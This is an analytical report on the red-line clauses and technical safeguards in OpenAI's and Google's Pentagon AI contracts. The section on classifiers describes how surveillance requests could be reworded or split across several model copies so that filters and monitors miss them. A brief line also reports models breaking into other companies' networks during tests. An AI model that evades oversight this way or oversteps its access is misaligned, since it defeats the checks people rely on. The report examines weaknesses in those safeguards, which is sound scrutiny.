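Before the amendment, OpenAI staff had also said that the contract didn't cover work under Title 50, the part of the US Code that generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group where Laperruque also works, replied that this would narrow the contract but "doesn't solve the problem". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, explains that the Defense Intelligence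 Agency also does some work under Title 10, which governs military operations, and that the two kinds of work can look very similar.

The exclusion may also be temporary. Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", and the two sides can sign a new agreement at any time.

### If the Pentagon rewrites Directive 3000.09

Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so looser rules are a realistic possibility. If the new version let armed drones choose and attack targets inside a marked zone with no operator involved, OpenAI's ban might no longer cover that use.

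According to OpenAI's post, the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if the government changes them. When someone on X asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Mulligan answered that OpenAI had intended the law at signing.

OpenAI's intent matters less than what the two sides wrote and both understood. The weapons ban applies where "Department policy requires human control". It gives no date, so it most naturally means the policy in force at the time. The guest post on Astral Codex Ten notes that the only dated reference is in a separate sentence about testing, which cites the directive of "25 January 2023". The surveillance statutes appear with years, such as the "FISA Act of 1978", but those years are part of their names, and Congress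 has amended that Act many times. Jain told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies.

Howard and Versweyveld argue more broadly that courts judge what is lawful by the law in force at the time of performance. In 1871 a railway gave an injured couple free passes for life, and in 1906 Congress banned free passes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the couple could no longer enforce the deal. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing competitors, and Congress later withdrew those rules. The banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes", which Howard and Versweyveld say included later ones. They add that parties who want the law at signing to govern use an explicit "freezing clause", and OpenAI hasn't published one.

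They are probably right about the wording but overstate what the cases prove. Those cases concern contracts that conflicted with a later law. A supplier and its customer can agree on limits stricter than the law without overriding it, and a contract can adopt an old edition of a standard as one of its terms. If the new directive merely allowed weapons under looser rules, the Pentagon could obey it and still keep a promise not to use OpenAI's models in them. In *Winstar*, the Court also held the government liable for breaking its promises to the savings banks. So OpenAI could have written a weapons ban that survived a new directive, but the published text doesn't appear to contain one.

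In the drone example, the new policy would no longer require human control inside the zone, so the contract would no longer forbid the model from directing attacks there. OpenAI could still point to the sentence on testing, under which AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld regard this as a description of existing policy, not a contractual duty. But the word "must" suggests a duty, and giving the policy's date would have been pointless if any later version were enough. If a tribunal agreed, the Pentagon would have to test the drones to the 2023 standard, but it could still let the tested drones attack people without anyone's approval.

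Even if OpenAI won the argument about dates, it would gain little on weapons, because the 2023 directive already lets the Pentagon decide how much human judgement is needed. It might gain more on surveillance. The Biden-era guidance against tracking people solely for exercising their rights was in force when OpenAI signed, but Trump rescinded it in June. Under OpenAI's reading of the contract, the Pentagon might still have to follow that guidance when using OpenAI's models. However, the published clauses don't name it, and it is unclear whether either side thinks it applies.

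A ban that follows current law can also expand. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that refers to human judgement and would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. If Congress passed a law that clearly required human control of autonomous weapons, OpenAI's ban would cover more without renegotiation.

### OpenAI's defence and its right to terminate

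OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as the wording, and says the safeguards make the red lines enforceable. It defends the wording by saying that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and never planned to use the models for it, and that the contract now makes the ban explicit. This describes the March text more accurately than the February one. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, wrote that the company wasn't "looking for loopholes", but conceded that "the devil is in the details".

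One of Mulligan's answers suggests that OpenAI may have accepted the February text in good faith. When asked on X whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept showed that the Pentagon disagrees and has bought such data for years. If OpenAI's negotiators shared her view of the law, "all lawful purposes" would have looked much safer to them than it was. The March amendment explicitly covers purchased data, so its protection depends less on who is right about the law.

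Mulligan also argued that critics can't distrust the government's reading of OpenAI's contract and still believe that Anthropic's restrictions would have held. The Decoder responds that Anthropic wanted explicit exclusions to leave less room for interpretation. Mulligan has a point, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and so also depended on the Pentagon's good faith. But so does The Decoder, because an official may need only a favourable legal opinion to get around OpenAI's wording, but would have to ignore a clear ban to break it.

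OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon breaks the terms, "as with any contract". The Intercept describes the deal as an update to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, which was probably an other transaction agreement like Anthropic's, so the ordinary duty to keep working during a dispute probably doesn't apply. If so, OpenAI's right to terminate depends on the details of the clause it negotiated, such as the notice period and who decides whether a breach has occurred. OpenAI hasn't published that clause.

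OpenAI's post describes a right to end the agreement over a violation, which is much narrower than a right to end it over a use the company dislikes. If the Pentagon's lawyers had approved the city ranking, OpenAI would have had little basis for terminating over it under the February text. It would have a reasonable claim of breach under the March text, which may be the amendment's most useful effect.

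Acting on that claim could be risky for OpenAI. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. A single termination over a real breach shouldn't count as repeatedly limiting use, but the Pentagon might not accept that there had been a breach, and it would be in a strong position to insist on its view. Altman told employees in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, and that "you do not get to make operational decisions", according to The Intercept and Tillipman.

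### What the unpublished terms could change

A few unpublished provisions could make OpenAI's position much stronger:

- A definition of surveillance that included analysing data the government already holds would remove Carson's objection.
- A freezing clause would support Mulligan's account of the weapons ban.
- A clause giving the specific bans priority over "all lawful purposes" would settle another doubt, since the authors of the guest post on Astral Codex Ten understand that later clauses don't automatically override that permission.
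- A right to suspend service during a dispute would be more useful than a right to terminate after one.

The missing terms could also weaken the safeguards, for example by making the Pentagon's interpretation final. Howard and Versweyveld presume that OpenAI published the language that best supported its case. That is a sensible guess about the weapons ban, but it is less convincing for the whole contract, because some terms may be secret for security reasons. In the 27 February version that The Intercept obtained, the government completely redacted a section called "System Oversight".

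Mulligan promised a fuller explanation of the relevant terms, but later told a critic that she wasn't "obligated to share contract language". Some OpenAI staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to concerned employees. That would have been a reasonable compromise if parts of the contract had to stay secret.

Rozenshtein suggested to The Intercept that OpenAI might know its red lines are "fake" and have written the contract for publicity, or that OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand the contract differently. Mulligan's statements about bought data and frozen law fit the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, the disagreement might not emerge until the Pentagon wanted to do something that OpenAI believed it had ruled out.

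## OpenAI's agreement: technical safeguards and the released contract papers

OpenAI says its red lines are enforceable mainly because of how it deploys its models. It cites running them only in the cloud, placing staff with security clearances alongside the users, and its "safety stack", meaning technical protections such as safety training, filters, classifiers and monitoring. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Mulligan as writing that usage policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything". In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak (2026) gave his personal view that the "true test of this deal is not the contract language" but the safeguards OpenAI builds and its ability to monitor the model.

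If they are right, the gaps in the published clauses matter less than they seem to. A classifier that blocks the profiling of Americans would stop an analyst regardless of how a lawyer reads "deliberate". But the public knows even less about these safeguards than about the clauses. None of the contract wording that OpenAI published mentions a safety stack, classifiers or the cloud, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own descriptions of them.

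### Running the model only in the cloud

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under this agreement because such weapons would need a model on the device itself, known as an edge deployment. This doesn't follow, because people already steer drones from far away and, as the guest post on Astral Codex Ten points out, a model in a data centre could do the same. The Decoder adds that a drone that gets its targeting decisions from a server is not an edge deployment, and a connection to a server does not put a human in charge of the decision.

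Barak's more practical defence is that autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they keep working when the enemy jams their communications, which requires a model on board. He also calls a large general-purpose model "an extremely poor fit" for directing a weapon. *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, written the same week, similarly argues that a weapon needs a model that is small, fast and good at spatial reasoning, and that the leading models were none of these.

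These are good reasons to doubt that the military would fly a drone with ChatGPT, but they are less convincing if a small program on the drone does the flying and aiming while the large model only chooses what to attack. A delay of a few seconds would rarely matter against a parked truck, and the connection would only have to last until the drone had its instructions. Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out only a weapon that the Pentagon had little reason to build with OpenAI's models. The contract's weapons clause and the safety stack are the only safeguards that could stop the more plausible design, in which the large model only chooses targets.

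Cloud deployment is more useful for giving OpenAI continued access to the model. The company says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, and can update its classifiers while the military is using the model. Anthropic could do neither with Claude Gov. If OpenAI's description is accurate, this is a big improvement. But OpenAI hasn't explained which records of classified work its staff receive, how quickly, or whether staff can act on them without the Pentagon's help.

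### Classifiers and refusals

According to Kahn, OpenAI's classifiers are meant to screen military users' prompts and block any that might cross a red line. The company may also fine-tune its models, which means training them further, so that they don't easily comply with such requests. A classifier is easier to change because OpenAI can replace it without training a new model.

Suppose again that a military unit wants to rank a city's residents by how likely they are to protest. A classifier would probably catch a request for exactly that. But an analyst could instead upload a table of numbered phones and ask the model to predict which ones will be at certain places next month. Nothing in that request shows that the phones belong to Americans or that the places are protest sites. The analyst might write it this way without meaning to deceive anyone, because people usually describe data problems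 like this.

Barak gives a similar example about tax. If AI agents replaced the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the agency's leaders could order audits of their political enemies, and an agent might have no way of knowing why it had been told to audit a particular person. A language model, in Barak's words, "is born at the beginning of a task and dies at its end", so it may lack the context that a human auditor gets from going home and reading the news.

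Surveillance is harder to detect if the unit divides up the work. *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* notes that a surveillance programme would use many copies of a model, and that each copy might have too little context to recognise the programme. In the city example, one copy could clean the location records, another could list the times and places of large gatherings, and a third could write code that scores each phone by how often it was near them. Each task is ordinary data work. The unit could then run the code on its own computers, so the ranking would never pass through OpenAI's classifiers.

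OpenAI could respond by looking for patterns across many requests. Barak believes AI can scale up oversight just as it can scale up surveillance. A second model could in principle review everything a unit had done over several weeks. To do that, OpenAI would need to keep records of classified work and combine them across projects, which secrecy rules may not allow. OpenAI has not said whether it does anything like this.

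Barak's best argument is that the safety stack doesn't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance involves so many people. If a project sent the model a separate request for each of a million residents, a classifier that caught only one request in a thousand would still flag about a thousand. This works if the misses are roughly random. But if the classifier misses one request because the wording reveals nothing suspicious, it will probably miss the others too. And a project that only asks the model to write a scoring program may need just a few requests.

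Barak acknowledges the difficulty of building safeguards for applications OpenAI is "less familiar with" while also dealing with clearances. Developers usually improve a classifier by studying examples of what it should catch, and few of OpenAI's researchers are likely to see how intelligence analysts phrase their requests. Barak writes that Altman has promised to begin with the least risky and most familiar work, which would give the company some time to learn.

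The city project might not need a classified network, since data from a commercial broker is often unclassified. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the military got its own version of ChatGPT for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. OpenAI's February post covered classified deployments, and it is unclear how many of the same safeguards protect this service.

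### Engineers and researchers with clearances

OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will help the government use the models, and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop" and improve the safeguards over time. In discussions of weapons, "in the loop" usually means that a person must approve an action before it happens. OpenAI has not claimed that its researchers will approve anything, so the phrase probably means only that they will stay informed. A national security lawyer consulted for the guest post on Astral Codex Ten was very sceptical that the Pentagon would let the researchers be meaningfully in the loop in sensitive settings.

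The embedded engineers are the safeguard best supported by independent evidence. A contract document dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, provides for OpenAI to embed engineers with the military and allows their deployment to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in each region of the world). But The Intercept describes their job as helping government employees set up and use the system. The document may also give them oversight duties, but any such duties are not public.

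People on site can supply context that a classifier lacks. An engineer who helps a unit connect a model to a database of Americans' movements will probably ask what the database is for. This is most likely on a large project that needs custom software. An engineer is much less likely to notice what an ordinary user does with a tool that already works, and a security clearance doesn't entitle anyone to look at projects they aren't working on.

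An engineer who did recognise a forbidden use would still have to report it. *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* argues that it is "asking a lot" to expect engineers to blow the whistle on a classified programme, because they could damage their careers and face legal liability. OpenAI could make reporting easier by naming a cleared manager with the authority to act on engineers' concerns. It hasn't said whether it has such a manager.

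### When the safety stack blocks something lawful

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, while its contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". Tillipman asks which provision takes precedence if the stack blocks a use that the law permits, and OpenAI has published nothing that answers this question.

This conflict is almost certain to arise, because a classifier cannot tell whether a request is lawful. Lawfulness often depends on facts outside the request, such as whether a judge has approved the monitoring. OpenAI therefore has to block something a classifier can recognise, for example requests to track people inside the United States. That rule would also block military investigators who have a court's permission to monitor an American suspected of spying. OpenAI could let users confirm that they have legal authority, but the unit ranking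 a city's residents could do the same, because the Pentagon's lawyers had approved its project.

The guest post on Astral Codex Ten identified only one way for OpenAI's safeguards to enforce its red lines, which was to block some lawful uses. Barak had suggested that they could. The post called it strange that OpenAI didn't present this as central to its approach or publish the contract term that guaranteed it. The criticism is fair, although OpenAI may have had a tactical reason for saying little. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits beyond the law, and advertising a technical means of enforcing such limits would have been provocative.

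Some evidence supports OpenAI. A few hours before the deal, Altman told employees that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. He also said the company would control how it implemented its safeguards, which models it deployed, and where. Goldman (2026) reported this in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, citing a person at the meeting and a written summary. But the agreement was not yet final when Altman spoke, and its terms may have changed.

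In January, Hegseth instructed the Department of War to avoid models with usage policy constraints on lawful uses. If Tillipman is right that the instruction covers technical guardrails, it discourages the department from accepting them. An internal memo can't cancel a right that the Pentagon has granted in a signed contract, but it can influence whether officials renew the contract and what they ask for when they do.

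Altman told employees on 3 March that operational decisions were not theirs to make, but that OpenAI would keep the right to design its own safety protocols, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems*. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* cites a person familiar with the meeting, who said the Pentagon was willing to hear the company's technical advice but not its opinions on whether a military action was a good idea.

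This division is sensible as long as nobody is relying on the model when it refuses. If a classifier blocks a request during an operation, OpenAI may see this as the result of a design choice it made months earlier, but to the commander it will look as if a company has just made an operational decision.

Altman hoped that having the best models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", a remark also reported in Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). Tillipman concludes that the government tolerates the safety stack but isn't bound by it. Altman may have been talking only about future business, in which case the remark is weak evidence about the contract. Still, a company with a firm contractual right wouldn't normally need the best product to have that right respected. Altman also expected at least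 one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If one does, OpenAI's ability to keep its safeguards could depend on how far ahead its models stay.

Trump's June memorandum made OpenAI's position harder, because the White House doesn't want any supplier to be able to block, degrade or alter a system that national security agencies depend on. A classifier blocks some uses, and an update that makes it stricter could count as degrading the system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as stopping such changes "without prior approval", which suggests that the Pentagon could accept safeguards it had approved beforehand.

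On that reading, OpenAI could keep its existing classifiers but might need permission to tighten them. If its researchers found that a unit was splitting up a surveillance project to avoid detection, they would have to ask the unit's own department to approve the fix, so OpenAI would have far less than "full discretion". It is unclear whether the Pentagon has applied the memorandum to OpenAI's contract. In September, three months after Trump signed the memorandum, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's tools still refuse uses that cross its red lines.

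### What the released papers commit the developers to

Evans was responding to the outlet's September 2026 reporting on the contract papers it obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped the outlet bring the suit. Most of the more than 400 pages come from the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, or from later amendments.

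The four companies took on much the same duties. Besides the prototypes, strategy advice and risk forecasts, they promised access to their best models and briefings on how those models perform and what people might soon use them for. The Pentagon could give them briefings on missions and threats, and data sets for testing models on military tasks. Google's additional duties included seminars on responsible AI and briefings on how America's adversaries use AI. Later amendments added more work, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

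A developer that receives the Pentagon's briefings will learn a lot about what the military wants from AI. This could help its researchers design better safeguards, because they would have a clearer idea of what a forbidden use might look like. But briefings about missions don't show what users asked the model to do, and none of the terms The Intercept describes require the Pentagon to provide a record of those requests.

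The risk forecasts won't fill that gap either. They are meant to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" from new models, so they cover what the technology might do rather than how the military uses it. Khlaaf objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and would prefer independent assessments. She also questions whether these companies are fit to help build guardrails, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

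### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested document is an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, labelled "P00003". Its list of deliverables for OpenAI includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines these as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept also obtained a document showing that OpenAI and the government signed off on a version of P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before the deal for classified networks.

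The outlet had reason to doubt OpenAI's explanation that this was a Pentagon draft whose wording the company had rejected. Its request asked for final, signed documents and explicitly excluded drafts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When the outlet asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether this was the final agreement, the lawyer confirmed it was the signed version.

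The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested the document might have been a draft. He promised a full account of how the Pentagon came to release it, but stopped answering the outlet's questions. Days later, the lawyer said it "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.

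The Pentagon's eventual denial was narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase didn't appear in any "active" contract with the company, which would be true even if an earlier contract had contained it.

OpenAI is probably telling the truth. Its denial is categorical, and the government has promised to release a document that could disprove it, so a lie would be reckless. Agencies also make mistakes when they release hundreds of pages. But the lawyer confirmed the document and then retracted the confirmation, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has produced the correct text, so some doubt is reasonable until one of them does.

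It is also unclear what the phrase would have required. Khlaaf thinks it likely means a model with "little or no safeguards". The Pentagon may instead have wanted fewer mistaken refusals, which would be reasonable, since a bomb disposal team needs a model that will discuss explosives. However, the definition makes no exception for the red lines, so a model that correctly refused to profile protesters would do worse by the contract's measure because its refusal rate would be higher.

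The phrase wouldn't necessarily have disabled every safeguard, because a model that almost never refuses can still run behind a strict classifier. But it would have removed the model's own refusals, the one safeguard that doesn't depend on OpenAI's access to the network. It would also have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's February statement that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

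The Mission Models themselves seem to have stayed in the agreement through the negotiations. The 27 February contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading on testing and refining them, but the government redacted all the text below it. So OpenAI probably agreed to develop special models for national security, as Anthropic had done with Claude Gov. How often those models refuse requests, and which requests they refuse, remains secret.

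### The redacted section on oversight

The "System Oversight" section of the 27 February document is fully redacted. It might give OpenAI the right to run its own classifiers, read their results and block requests. It could just as well describe how the Pentagon supervises the system, or give the Pentagon the power to approve changes to OpenAI's safeguards. The section's existence is weak evidence that the two sides negotiated something about oversight, but it doesn't show which side got the better terms.

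The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI. This does not show that those companies negotiated no oversight, because the only agreement for classified networks in the release was OpenAI's. The government had not yet handed over the equivalent documents from the other developers, and their 2025 prototype agreements are weak evidence of what they signed in 2026. Neither a further release nor the corrected version of P00003 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

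## Google's agreement: limits without a veto

On 27 April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a company spokesperson who described the deal as an amendment to an existing Pentagon contract. The amendment's text isn't public, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from The Information, a technology news site that cited a person familiar with the matter.

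Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises that account. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", and three other terms bear on Google's red lines:

- The two sides agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control".
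- Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", in the wording given in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The reported limits on surveillance and weapons are probably close to what the two sides signed, because Google's spokespeople have used nearly the same words in public. The term about filters is less certain because The Information paraphrased it, and readers can't tell from a paraphrase whether Google may refuse a request.

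### "Should not" and "shall not"

A party that does something a contract says it "shall not" do is in breach, whereas "should not" ordinarily expresses advice or a shared expectation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long defined "shall" as "the imperative" and "should" as an expected course of action "unless inappropriate for a particular circumstance". Google's agreement may fall outside that regulation, as Anthropic's 2025 award did, but the lawyers on both sides would have known how the two words differ.

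According to The Decoder, Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who criticised OpenAI's February terms, thinks Google's phrase has no legal weight. He reads it as a signal that such uses would be unwelcome, not as a term the Pentagon could breach. OpenAI's March amendment on domestic surveillance is firmer because the text Tillipman quotes uses "shall not", which creates a duty, although its qualifications give the Pentagon room to argue about what that duty covers.

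Suppose a military unit used Gemini to rank a city's residents by how likely they were to protest, and Google found out a year later. Under a "shall not" clause, Google could claim a breach and seek whatever remedy the contract gave it. Under the reported clause, Google might have no breach to claim, because the two sides had agreed only that such a use was a bad idea.

Bullock is probably right, although a tribunal can treat "should" as binding if the rest of a document shows that the parties meant it to be. The sentence's opening words, "the parties agree", help Google slightly because they make it a joint statement. But the same agreement permits every lawful purpose and denies Google a veto, so it would be hard to show that the Pentagon meant to accept a prohibition.

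The words "not intended for" resemble a product warning. They might protect Google in a lawsuit, but they don't restrict the Pentagon. If Gemini helped choose the wrong target and someone sued Google, the company could answer that it had never offered the model for that purpose.

Google may have proposed some of the weak wording itself. Before the signing, The Information reported that Google had proposed extra language to prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight and control. If the report is right, Google suggested "appropriate," the vaguest word in the clause. It is unclear whether Google also proposed "should not" or conceded it to the Pentagon.

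Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Directive 3000.09 has the same problem, since the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. The clause also leaves unclear whether domestic mass surveillance is always unwelcome or only unwelcome without human oversight. If the latter, the unit in the example could satisfy the clause by having an officer check the list of likely protesters.

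Google's clause is broader than its competitors' limits in one respect, because it mentions target selection. OpenAI's published ban concerns a model that "independently" directs weapons, and Amodei's definition concerns weapons that operate without any human involvement. Google's clause could therefore cover a model that only proposes targets for an officer to approve, if the officer's review was too cursory. If the clause had said "shall not" and defined "appropriate", it might have been the strictest of the three weapons limits.

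### No veto, and filters the customer can change

The sentence about vetoes is less unusual than it sounds, because suppliers have no veto under ordinary procurement rules either. If the agreement also contained a firm ban, Google couldn't stop an operation that violated it but could complain of a breach afterwards. The agreement as reported has no such ban, so Google would have no clear breach to complain of.

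Google could still object to an unlawful use, because the sentence covers only "lawful" decisions. But the Pentagon's lawyers would already have judged the project lawful before it began. Google may also have a general right to end the contract, though the published accounts don't mention one. Such a right would let Google leave but wouldn't require the Pentagon to respect the limit.

Google's clause has some value even though Google can't enforce it. Like Anthropic's bans, it could make Pentagon lawyers more cautious about a project or give an insider something to cite, and Google could refer to it when deciding whether to renew the agreement. But it is a weaker limit, because officials can comply with it just by considering whether the uses that Anthropic's policy banned are appropriate.

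The remaining safeguards are technical. Gemini might refuse to rank the residents, or a filter might block the request, regardless of the contract's wording. But Google has reportedly promised to help change these safeguards at the customer's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its equivalent protections.

The term probably covers more than the Gemini content filters that ordinary developers can already loosen, since the Pentagon wouldn't need a special promise to change those. A military user may have a fairly innocent reason to loosen filters, such as needing the model to read graphic battlefield reports. But if the term has no exception for the two red lines, the unit could ask Google to remove the filter that had blocked it, and Google would have to help.

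A demand that Gemini stop refusing to score Americans using their location records would clearly show Google what the unit was doing, and Google might not find out any other way. Google could then ask questions or delay, but it would be in a weak position to refuse, and any employee who knew about the request would probably have a duty of secrecy.

### What "API access" lets Google see

Google's spokespeople have stressed that the Pentagon gets "API access" to commercial models. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The phrase suggests some supervision, because developers who use Gemini this way normally send their requests to Google's own data centres, where Google can check them for forbidden uses.

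Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the agreement, thinks this is misleading. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) guesses that Google supplies servers for a secure government data centre with no connection back to the company. Military programs would send requests to those servers through an API, but Google would never receive them.

Turner presents this as a guess, but it fits what Google sells. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Google Cloud announced in May 2025 that the Pentagon had authorised its "air-gapped" equipment, which is isolated from outside networks, for secret work. The company said customers could run Gemini there and at the Top Secret level. Google's statement that access includes "Google infrastructure" doesn't contradict Turner, since the company can supply hardware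 without being able to read what passes through it.

If he is right, Google can't see prompts or intervene, which is roughly the position Anthropic was in with Claude Gov, and Google's written limit is weaker. OpenAI claims it can verify how the military uses its models, but Google hasn't made a comparable claim about this agreement.

### The employees' letter

On the day of the signing, more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, sent a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai asking him to reject all classified work. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, the signatories included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. About a third asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

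The employees' main argument was that even Google's own representatives can't find out what the military does with the model on a classified network. They concluded that the only way to guarantee that Google had no part in serious harm was "to reject any classified workloads". This avoids the difficulty of wording limits, because the military can't misuse a model that Google never delivers. It would also rule out work that few people object to, such as defending military networks against hackers. Turner thought this was the wrong place for a limit, but he signed because he preferred it to having none.

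After the signing, Turner wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Turner campaigned against the deal for months and isn't neutral, but his reading of the clause matches Bullock's.

In March he had also drafted an alternative, 25 pages of proposed terms that banned profiling people who weren't already under investigation and AI targeting without human control over each attack. Defences against incoming missiles were exempt. If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", it would have to show Google the legal memoranda behind its intended uses, and a neutral auditor would check how it used AI in targeting. These provisions address the employees' complaint about secrecy without requiring Google to give up all classified work.

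Turner says that Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to senior policy staff, who never sent him an assessment. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away. He seems right about the Pentagon, which had just refused two much shorter bans from Anthropic.

The letter didn't change the contract. Employee protest helped end a Pentagon project at Google in 2018, but current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that they no longer had the same influence. One researcher blamed job cuts across the industry for making it harder to organise, and said it felt as if Google had made the deal "in the dark".

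Some opponents resigned instead. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had left. This appears to be René Mayrhofer of Android platform security, whom Turner names. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had called himself "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, left in October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight wasn't sufficient for military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, left the same month over this agreement and Google's cloud contract with Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal.

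### Google's defence

*Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract the day after it was signed. The company also told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Jenn Crider, a spokesperson, said Google was one of many companies supporting national security and remained committed to "the private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (eWeek, *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*).

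Google calls the view it is committed to a "consensus", and the Pentagon has also said that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If Google's commitment is to a view its customer already shares, the clause is a presentational safeguard by Google's own description. It records the Pentagon's stated intentions and adds no protection if those intentions change.

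Google also argues that providing commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" is a responsible way to support national security. By April, the terms were close to standard, since OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar permissions for classified work. Google therefore wasn't unusually compliant, but the fact that other companies accepted similar terms isn't evidence that the terms restrain anyone.

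Hassabis has given a more interesting reason for avoiding fixed limits. In a passage Turner quotes from *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, he says that people who set firm limits years in advance will probably "draw the lines in the wrong places". He also doubts that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. He thinks it is better to earn colleagues' trust and be present when the company makes its decisions.

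Technology does change quickly, and a badly chosen ban can block useful work, but this reasoning only helps if someone at Google gets to decide difficult cases. Under the April agreement, those cases arise inside the Pentagon. Turner also asks what Hassabis's presence achieved, given that the deal has no binding limits. Hassabis may have prevented something worse in ways outsiders couldn't see.

Google also had a strong practical reason to sign. After what had happened to Anthropic, Google might have lost the contract by insisting on a firm clause, without preventing any use of AI. Turner thinks a second refusal, from a company as large as Google, could have encouraged the rest of the industry to resist, but both predictions are hard to test.

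### Turning down the work instead

Google has limited its military work more effectively by declining some of it. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and the company let its contract expire. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, so the decision cost Google little at the time.

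That year, Google also published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to do so, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". According to Turner, the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion government contract in 2018.

Both pledges were still only Google's own rules, and the company removed them on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. The new principles call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights, but they don't list weapons or surveillance as work Google will refuse. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that the company had always required the benefits to substantially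 outweigh the risks. Turner replies that people commit to a principle beforehand so that they can't argue themselves out of it later.

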